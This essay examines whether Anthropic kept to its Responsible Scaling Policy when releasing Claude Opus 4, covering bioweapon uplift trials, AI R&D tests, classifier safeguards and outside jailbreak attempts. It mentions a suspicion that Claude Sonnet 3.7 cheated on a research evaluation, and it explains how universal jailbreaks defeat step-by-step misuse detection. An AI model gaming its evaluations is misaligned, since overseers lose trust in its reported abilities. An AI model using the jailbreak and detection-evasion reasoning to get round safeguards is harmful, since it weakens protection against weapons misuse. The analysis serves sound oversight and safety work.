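# Zvi Mowshowitz on whether Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy for Claude Opus 4

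## What did Anthropic's policy require, and what did Mowshowitz set out to judge?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It sets out in advance which abilities call for which safeguards, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. For twenty months, Anthropic released every model under its baseline safeguards. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the next level of safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

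Three days later, in *Claude 4 You*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised that decision and criticised some of what surrounded it. Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers AI news at great length. He called himself a "rogue journalist about AI" in an interview for *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. In the show notes to its 2026 episode *Pick Your Poison*, the podcast The Cognitive Revolution called him the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle.

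Most of Mowshowitz's post deals with the model's odd behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests and the angry reaction online. He discusses the RSP in two places. Near the start, he covers the decision to activate the stronger protections, what they consist of, how much they will annoy users and how Anthropic organised its testing. Near the end, he covers the tests for dangerous capabilities and his remaining complaints.

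Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy applied to the release of Claude Opus 4. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, and differed from version 2.1 mainly in a footnote about which insiders Anthropic's security had to protect against. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so version 2.2 is no longer in force.

### Levels, standards and thresholds

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), an AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of protections. Until October 2024 Anthropic also used the term to grade models, and that usage still appears in phrases like "an ASL-3 model". Each level has a Deployment Standard, which covers measures against misuse of the model by customers or Anthropic's own staff, and a Security Standard, which covers measures against theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone who steals the weights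 can run the model without its safeguards.

ASL-2 was the baseline in May 2025. Its deployment standard required Anthropic to publish model cards, enforce a usage policy, train models to refuse harmful requests, and pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks (single prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests). Its security standard required defences that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers.

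ASL-3 sets stricter requirements for both deployment and security. The deployment measures must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and Anthropic breaks this requirement into seven criteria. The security measures must keep the model's weights highly protected against theft by most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and, with exceptions, Anthropic's own employees. ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. When Claude Opus 4 was released, Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, except to say that it expected ASL-4 security to protect against theft by states.

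A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that obliges Anthropic to move to stronger protections. Version 2.2 has four, and the one that matters most for Claude Opus 4 is CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to acquire and use these weapons. The baseline is what the same people could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the outset. Once a model reaches CBRN-3, both halves of ASL-3 apply.

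This definition is imprecise. The main text requires that the help extend to making or obtaining weapons *and* deploying them, while the appendix requires only obtaining, producing *or* deploying them, which is much easier to satisfy. Anthropic also concedes in footnotes that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of particular capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, but doesn't publish it because it considers the list sensitive. An outsider who wants to know whether a model has crossed CBRN-3 therefore has only the general definition to go by.

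A model reaches the CBRN-4 threshold if it can substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced national programme that already has expert teams. Anthropic's working version of the threshold is whether the model can help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons group. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4.

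The remaining two thresholds concern AI research. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Despite its number, this threshold requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, not ASL-4. It also requires a written case that Anthropic has identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the public report on the model's testing, calls AI R&D-4 "ASL-4 autonomy". AI R&D-5 is the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically, fitting two years of growth in effective training compute at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic's policy lets it rule out both thresholds if a model cannot yet carry out, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

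### The procedure in version 2.2

The process starts with a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that Anthropic tested thoroughly. Either of two conditions triggers a full assessment. The first is a fourfold rise in effective compute, measured by automated tests in the risky domains. Effective compute expresses better performance as if it all came from more computing power, so a fourfold rise means that the model has improved by as much as the older one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computation, even if some of the gain came from better algorithms. The second condition is six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques, because Anthropic had no good way to measure what those improvements add. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing unless the Responsible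 Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, chooses to order a full assessment.

A model that does meet one goes on to the comprehensive assessment, which ought to finish within about a month. Here the burden of proof falls on safety. Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, even allowing for the ordinary improvements that a moderately resourced group could add after release. It must satisfy four criteria:

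1. *Threat model mapping.* Anthropic has to make a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and most consequential ways in which someone could do harm with the model, and that it has not left a substantial risk untested.
2. *Evaluations.* It has to run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a poor score comes from the model and not from a badly built test.
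3. *Elicitation.* It has to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw the capability out. Since attackers may jailbreak the model or steal it, the testers must work with versions that have no safety training to get in the way.
4. *Forecasting.* It has to estimate, informally, how much further training and better techniques will raise the scores before the next round of testing.

Most of the individual tests are what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. If the model scores below a set mark, the company can be confident that it lacks the capability. A rule-in evaluation aims to show that a model does have the capability, and is harder to run because it usually requires a trial with human participants. If a model reaches the mark on a rule-out evaluation, Anthropic has one less piece of evidence that the model is safe, but the result doesn't show that it is dangerous.

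Anthropic then gathers the findings in a Capability Report, which argues that the model is far enough below each threshold and recommends what to do about deployment. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. They also collect comments from inside and outside the company, ordinarily to improve the next assessment. In high-stakes cases they will "likely" ask for comments before deciding, though the policy doesn't promise this.

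The policy's most important rule for judging the release of Claude Opus 4 is that if Anthropic cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. The rule applies even without proof that the model can help build a weapon. A footnote anticipates that this situation might last for some time, with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold but that Anthropic cannot show, to its own satisfaction, are far enough below it.

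For a model at the first step up, Anthropic then upgrades to the required ASL-3 safeguards while carrying out a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. The follow-up uses the same method as the first assessment but tests the model against the higher thresholds. For each of the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic writes a Safeguards Report setting out what it has implemented and why it meets the standard. The same two people decide whether the case is good enough, and they must re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. If the case is not good enough, Anthropic must restrict deployment and further scaling, although it may use interim measures that give equivalent assurance.

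Under version 2.2, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide to release a model, they must first share the decision, the reports behind it and any feedback with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. Neither body has to approve the release.

Finally, the policy requires Anthropic to publish key information about its evaluation and safeguards when it deploys a model, including summaries of the two kinds of report with sensitive details removed. Anthropic must also notify a relevant US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2. For Claude Opus 4, the public material included the system card, which runs to more than 120 pages; *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how Anthropic implemented both halves of the standard; and a further Anthropic report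 on the deployment safeguards alone.

### Who checks

Anthropic oversees its own compliance with the policy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of non-compliance and tells the Board about cases that pose a material risk. Staff can report anonymously, with a promise of protection from retaliation, and can take a complaint about the officer's own conduct to a member of the Board. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a model meets the rules. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic also follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive on what it means, and tries to clarify the wording in the next version.

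Anthropic undertakes to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. This is the only outside check, and it covers only procedure, such as whether a report existed and reached the right people, not whether the report's conclusions were sound. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the time of the release, the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI and plans like the RSP were voluntary. Mowshowitz adds that companies were not even required to have such a policy, which he thinks should be the bare minimum.

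Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text before it takes effect and log the differences, so outsiders can at least see what changed and when.

### The letter and the spirit

Asking whether Anthropic followed the RSP can mean asking about the policy's letter or its spirit. Following the letter meant completing every step in the right order, with the evidence, documents and sign-offs that version 2.2 calls for. Following the spirit meant acting like a company that wanted the policy to work, rather than one looking for a way to avoid it, when the evidence was unclear and the stronger protections were burdensome.

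In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic reported a small number of cases in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of its requirements. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easier to accept for the delay than for the weak tests, because a test that doesn't bring out what a model can do can let a dangerous model pass. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had reasons, since rushed tests are worse, but the change shows why compliance with the letter of a policy is only limited reassurance when the company bound by the rules also writes them.

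Mowshowitz judges whether Anthropic followed the spirit of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He asks whether a company that may face real risk looks for a technical reason why its precautions do not apply yet, or acts as if there is danger because it does not know whether there is. He thinks any sane risk manager does the latter, and concludes that "Anthropic has passed this test."

Much of what Mowshowitz praises as the spirit of the policy is already in its text, though. The policy requires Anthropic to treat a model it cannot clear as having crossed the threshold, so uncertainty already counts as danger. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the release, restates that rule and describes the decision as erring on the side of caution, under a policy that lets Anthropic apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. Good or bad faith matters mostly in deciding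 whether a model is "sufficiently" far below a threshold. A company that badly wanted to avoid the burden of ASL-3 could probably have convinced itself that Opus 4 was, and Mowshowitz's verdict is best read as credit to Anthropic for not doing so.

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of how it tested the model and who signed off, and he comments on individual results, but he does not check the process against each requirement of version 2.2 of the policy. He comes closest in an unfinished sentence about the security footnote that Anthropic changed on 14 May, where he raises whether the company was "previously out of compliance", given that the weights needed protecting whether or not the model was on sale.

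## Did Anthropic follow its procedure when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3?

As far as the published record shows, Anthropic followed its procedure for Claude Opus 4. It tested the model, could not show that it was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, and applied the protections its policy prescribes for that case. Anthropic described applying them as a choice, although its policy required it. It is less certain that Anthropic followed its procedure for Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable model it released the same day under ASL-2.

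### The argument from ruling out

Mowshowitz bases his verdict on the principle that "what matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in." He thinks proof of danger is useful because it tells a company what it is dealing with, but that a company shouldn't wait for it. He treats a model that might soon need ASL-3 as already needing it.

His reason is that adding protections too early is easier to undo than adding them too late. A company can always relax protections that turn out to be unnecessary, but if someone steals a model's weights while security is weak, improving security later won't get them back.

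Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably decide that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 yet and move it back to ASL-2. He argued that this would show the system working as designed, and that a company that never adopts more protection than it needs and later scales it back is protecting too little.

There is no sign that Anthropic ever stepped back from ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 in November 2025, and it applied the same ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 5 as to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Opus 5 system card (2026). The change log that Anthropic later added to Opus 4's system card runs to September 2025 and lists only a footnote, some formatting and a correction to an unrelated coding test. The more likely explanation seems to be that stronger models kept arriving, so Anthropic had little occasion to relax its protections. By Mowshowitz's own rule, however, the lack of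 a step back might mean that Anthropic sets its protections too low.

### How close did Opus 4 come to CBRN-3?

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote the Capability Report, and a second internal team criticised it before the final decision. The report counted the scores of every version tested during training, including those without safety training. These steps match the policy, though the account of them is Anthropic's own.

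The most discussed test was a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divides each group's score by the control group's to get the uplift, which was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The uplift for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53× under the same rubric. Every participant made at least one critical error.

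Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less in this trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which was acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out that the model needed ASL-3. That was sensible. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 2.86×, and a three-point difference could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The decision is also better evidence for Mowshowitz's verdict than anything he cites, because Anthropic could have used a result below its own threshold as a technical reason to stay at ASL-2 and did not.

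Mowshowitz instead criticized the 5× threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have been only a 4× uplift. A 5× uplift is possible only if the control group scores 20% or less.

Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because a group starting from 25% can gain at most 75 points. If it means a score of 80%, the Opus 4 group fell 17 points short.

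The objection is correct, but it doesn't undermine the decision about Opus 4. Ruling a model out depended on the 2.8× mark, which a group could reach by scoring 70%. The flaw would matter more for a later model, which could help novices write perfect plans without reaching the ratio that Anthropic associates with significant additional risk.

The trial was one test among several:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
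|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Expert level on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
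| Laboratory skills (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four parts | Near it on three | Reached it on three |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | One fully working design | None | None |

The virology tasks weakened the case for ASL-2 more than the planning trial did. They tested whether the model, working as an agent with tools, could complete the long design and laboratory-planning work involved in acquiring a pathogen. Scores between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds called for further evaluation. On the first task, Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold when scored on the best of five attempts. Anthropic commented only that the results increased its level of concern.

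Some results pointed the other way. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considers the human grading on those questions unreliable. The image questions were no longer informative, because Sonnet 3.7 already beat the experts on them.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps toward a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested."

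Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the danger more bluntly. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes him as saying that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." Anthropic is more cautious in the system card, where it says that it is unsure how uplift in a written exercise carries over to the real world, and that experts disagree about how much the need for hands-on laboratory skill still hinders attackers.

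Results this mixed make it very hard to argue that Opus 4 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, though they don't prove that the model had crossed it.

### The doubt about Sonnet 4

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical that Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 or other models weaker than Opus 4. He asked how Anthropic could be sure that the model would not substantially help amateurs who used every method available to a realistic attacker to improve its performance. He thought the evidence was weak, and models already beat virology experts on some of the best available tests. He had the same doubts, or stronger ones, about other companies' models, and credited Anthropic with explaining itself more openly.

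The system card partly supports his doubt. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, both in the range that called for more evaluation, so neither task ruled out the capability of concern. Anthropic wrote that the model remained below its rule-in threshold. That is true, but the policy's test is whether Anthropic can rule the capability out. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic went further and said that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

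Anthropic had more evidence. Deloitte's testers found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less capable than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× was also well under the 2.8× mark. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

All this shows fairly convincingly that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4. It is weaker evidence that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic seems to have applied the ruling-out standard less strictly here. Mowshowitz does not pursue this. He says the Sonnet 4 results raised little concern, though he notices that the two models scored almost the same on a set of hard software tasks. By his own principle, Sonnet 4 deserved more of his attention than Opus 4, because Anthropic released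 it without the extra protections.

### Ruling out the next thresholds

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. For CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, it had three main pieces of evidence:

- *Creative biology.* On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. Anthropic called this weak evidence, because nobody knows what score would be dangerous and because a series of small gains can hide the crossing of a threshold.
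- *Computational biology.* All the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six tasks. On the other two, many answers came in above the lower mark, though Anthropic found that models could get some high scores by looking up or remembering published results.
- *Expert questioning.* One bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days with the model. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training.

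Two of the three rely heavily on the comparison with Sonnet 3.7, so their strength depends on Anthropic's earlier finding that Sonnet 3.7 was far from the threshold. Anthropic also described its work on this threat as preliminary. Its conclusion is plausible, but a single expert over two days is weak support for the claim "still far from the ASL-4 threshold."

The case on AI R&D-4 is fuller. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lets Anthropic rule out this threshold by showing that a model has not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic used two tests for this checkpoint. In the first, Opus 4 had to fix real software bugs that would each take an engineer more than an hour. It solved 16.6 of 42 on average, below the test's threshold of 21. In the second, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it had to write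 an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. It succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above the 20% threshold. Anthropic declared the second test no longer valid for ruling models out.

With one of its two checkpoint tests gone, Anthropic needed the harder tests aimed at AI R&D-4. On a set of small research projects modelled on its own researchers' work, Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the 0.6 at which Anthropic would have looked more closely. Strangely, the older Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher, at 0.440. Anthropic suggested that it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7, while Mowshowitz suspected that Sonnet 3.7 had cheated without anyone noticing. If Anthropic is right, the test understated what Opus 4 could do, which the policy requires Anthropic to avoid, though prompts would have to explain a very large gap.

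Results on the remaining tests varied more. Opus 4 sped up one piece of machine-learning code by a factor of 73, a record for that test, and one of its attempts to train a simulated four-legged robot beat the threshold. But its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed only 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones, against a target of 90%. Anthropic also surveyed four of its researchers, who had each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, and all four said it could not fully replace a junior colleague.

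Taken together, this is good evidence that Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4. Anthropic was already applying the ASL-3 Security Standard that the threshold requires, so if it had failed to rule out AI R&D-4, its main extra duty would have been to produce the written case on the risks from misaligned goals.

### A choice or an obligation?

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and in that case its policy requires them. Anthropic's announcement, however, presented the move to ASL-3 as caution that the policy "allows," and Anthropic called the move "precautionary and provisional."

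Two points favor Anthropic's wording. First, after releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them. The policy did not require that decision when Anthropic made it. Second, in the policy's footnote on such models, Anthropic writes that it would "thus choose to implement the Required Safeguards."

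Neither the word "choose" in the footnote nor Anthropic's ongoing study of the model changes what the policy required on release day. The footnote is attached to the sentence that creates the obligation, so "choose" looks like loose drafting rather than an exemption. The policy permitted release only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic had not shown the first, so it could only release Opus 4 under ASL-3 or wait. It did not have to wait because it had chosen to prepare the safeguards early.

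The wording matters most for how Anthropic could have removed the protections. It said that it might do so if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy requires the model to be *sufficiently below* the threshold, so a model just short of it might not qualify. Anthropic may only have been simplifying for a public announcement. But a company that thinks of its protections as voluntary could find it easier to drop them after concluding only that the model has not surpassed the threshold.

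Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, used wording closer to the policy's. He wrote that his favourite thing about Claude 4 was that "the model is so strong that we had to turn on additional safety mitigations." "Had to" is right, but Mowshowitz objected to the boast. He pointed out that tests for dangerous abilities are still tests of ability, so a company that announces stronger safeguards is also advertising a stronger model. He sees the same habit at every lab, especially OpenAI. His complaint was about phrasing, but it also weakens his praise, because activating ASL-3 is weaker evidence of a company's good faith if it also helps sell the model.

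### Ruling out became harder

Anthropic's later experience suggests that further testing often can't settle the question, although Mowshowitz's approach assumes that it eventually can. By February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

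The same thing happened with AI R&D-4. Also in February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like." So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covers some of the same ground as the written case on misaligned goals. But whereas Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 after admitting that it could not rule out the threshold, it kept its finding that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold and added the report as a safeguard because it did not fully trust that finding.

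Mowshowitz grew more critical over the same period. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), he called keeping that model at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision." Anthropic had said it could have produced an ASL-4-level safety report for the model if necessary. Mowshowitz wanted it to write the report, because he did not want companies to get used to saying they could show something instead of showing it. A few months later, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he still thought ASL-3 was correct for the new model, but he warned that "the process Anthropic uses is breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

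## Did the misuse safeguards and the outside testing meet the policy's standard?

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to show that its safeguards against misuse met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which requires them to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question." Anthropic probably met its own lenient interpretation of the standard, but its strongest safeguard covered only biological weapons. The best-known complaint about outside testing, that Apollo Research never examined the finished model, is fair but has little to do with the policy.

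### The seven criteria

The standard has seven criteria, and Anthropic matched each one to measures it had taken. Red-teaming here means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways someone could misuse the model catastrophically | Consultations with biosecurity experts |
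| Defence in depth | Build several layers, each able to catch what earlier layers miss | Classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Attacks on research and pre-release versions, bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix breaches before they add meaningfully to the danger | Retraining classifiers on new jailbreaks |
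| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and review it regularly | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Set rules for giving some users a less restricted model under equivalent controls | Vetted exemptions |
| Third-party environments | Document that the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access controls everywhere |

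The main addition was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor user inputs and Claude's outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three categories (prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to the threat) and generated artificial examples of each.

More powerful classifiers check the traffic afterwards, too late to stop a conversation but able to reveal a jailbreak that the real-time classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to search forums and black markets for them. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vets them by hand.

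When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and trains a new classifier to block them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The method also increased mistaken blocking, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

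Outsiders can't check all seven criteria because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models and its documentation on partners' platforms internal. The public report falls short of the policy on monitoring. Anthropic lists what it will watch and predicts that serious, publicly known jailbreaks will be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. But this is a forecast rather than a limit, and Anthropic describes its possible responses as "potential courses of action rather than commitments." The unredacted report may contain firmer commitments.

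### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

Anthropic read the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone build these weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected two stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to stop every attack on the paths it had identified. It argued that the policy's criteria on repair and monitoring assume that some defences will fail, and that the policy calls for measures in proportion to the risk.

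That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a standard can demand more than "significant obstacles" without demanding perfection. This standard is about persistent attempts, and a safeguard can be a significant obstacle to most people and still fail against a skilled group that keeps trying. Anthropic's best defence is that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it wrote the commitment, and it says the standard was meant to end that.

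Mowshowitz similarly thinks ASL-3 is meant to make jailbreaks harder to carry out and easier to detect, and that it won't stop a sufficiently determined attacker. He does not ask whether that counts as "robust."

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic's experts told it that making such a weapon is slow, difficult and prone to failure, so the company assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. For that reason, it did not try to block individual facts that are easy to find elsewhere, or to defend against jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

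Mowshowitz found this emphasis "weird" at first, because safeguards that can't keep the model from giving away a simple chemical formula seemed unlikely to protect a recipe with many steps. As he understands it, having many steps helps the safeguards. Each step can fail, and each gives Anthropic another chance to notice the misuse, particularly if it looks for suspicious patterns across a whole conversation. If every step also needs its own custom jailbreak, succeeding at one doesn't make success at the next much more likely, and each step adds to the attacker's work.

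A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and Anthropic has a 10% chance of detecting the attacker at each. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets through all of them undetected with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so Anthropic catches the attempt about 88% of the time.

The 88% figure assumes that detection at each step is independent of the others, which a universal jailbreak undermines. In the extreme case, a single method either escapes detection at every step or gets caught at the first. The chance of detection over twenty steps then falls to 10%, the same as for one step.

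Fixing vulnerabilities quickly can restore some of the protection. Anthropic says it can often fix one within one to ten days, though a fundamental one might take weeks or months. An attacker whose project lasts months would then need several jailbreaks, one after another.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that attackers need the model for a long time. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a good plan from the model quickly, then carry it out without further help. Its weapon-planning trial makes that possibility hard to dismiss, because Opus 4 greatly improved novices' plans within two days. The plans still had critical errors, which is some evidence that attackers would have to come back for more help. But the trial measured the kind of short interaction that Anthropic left out of its main analysis.

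### The evidence that the safeguards hold

Anthropic's largest body of evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions with one general method, called a universal jailbreak. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

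Both results concern earlier classifiers, and those in the public challenge guarded against chemical weapons, which the classifiers on Opus 4 did not cover at release. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, which could make them weaker. However, a near-final version of them blocked 98.3% of a set of known successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the 3,000 hours of testing. These results are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that the system customers used would stop new attacks.

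Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help people plan how to acquire a virus. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a model guarded by classifiers, along with a working jailbreak written by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Getting around the classifiers had apparently damaged the answers enough to make them useless. But the trial could have missed a modest benefit because the groups were small and it tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would damage the answers as much.

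### FAR AI's test and the gap in coverage

Soon after the release, FAR AI, an AI safety research group, said it had got past the safeguards within six hours. Mowshowitz reported this as a universal jailbreak that Anthropic had missed.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, someone writing on Anthropic's behalf replied that FAR AI's attack concerned chemical weapons, so the strongest protections did not cover it. Anthropic had started with biological weapons because it believed they accounted for the vast majority of the risk. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had added this limit to its announcement after the jailbreaks appeared, but found it in the earliest archived copies.

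Such a result may or may not breach the red-teaming criterion, which requires Anthropic to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The criterion sets no number of hours or pass mark because, according to a footnote, the right mark depends on how well Anthropic monitors and repairs the system. A six-hour success would weaken Anthropic's case if it involved biology, since its own red-teamers had needed at least 33 hours. Even then, the safeguards would fail the standard only if the method worked consistently, the answers were good enough to help an attacker, and Anthropic was slow to fix the problem.

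The rapid-repair criterion doesn't excuse the failure to stop this attack either. Anthropic can quickly retrain a classifier that has missed an attack, but no classifier covered chemical attacks like this one. That gap came from Anthropic's decision about which threats to cover. On a plain reading, "the capability in question" means everything in the CBRN-3 threshold, not only biological weapons.

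Anthropic's narrower reading is defensible if biological weapons account for nearly all the risk. But its case for that rests on threat models it doesn't publish, and it ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own because it prioritized biology. The gap in coverage is therefore a stronger reason than FAR AI's jailbreak to doubt that Anthropic met the standard.

Mowshowitz also noted that the new measures did not yet target chemical weapons. He worried that Anthropic's distinctions might not be "fully real" and that its defences might not be very robust, but concluded that "for now the odds are it probably works out?" The published tests support about that much confidence for biological weapons and much less for the other three kinds.

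### Apollo Research and the missing retest

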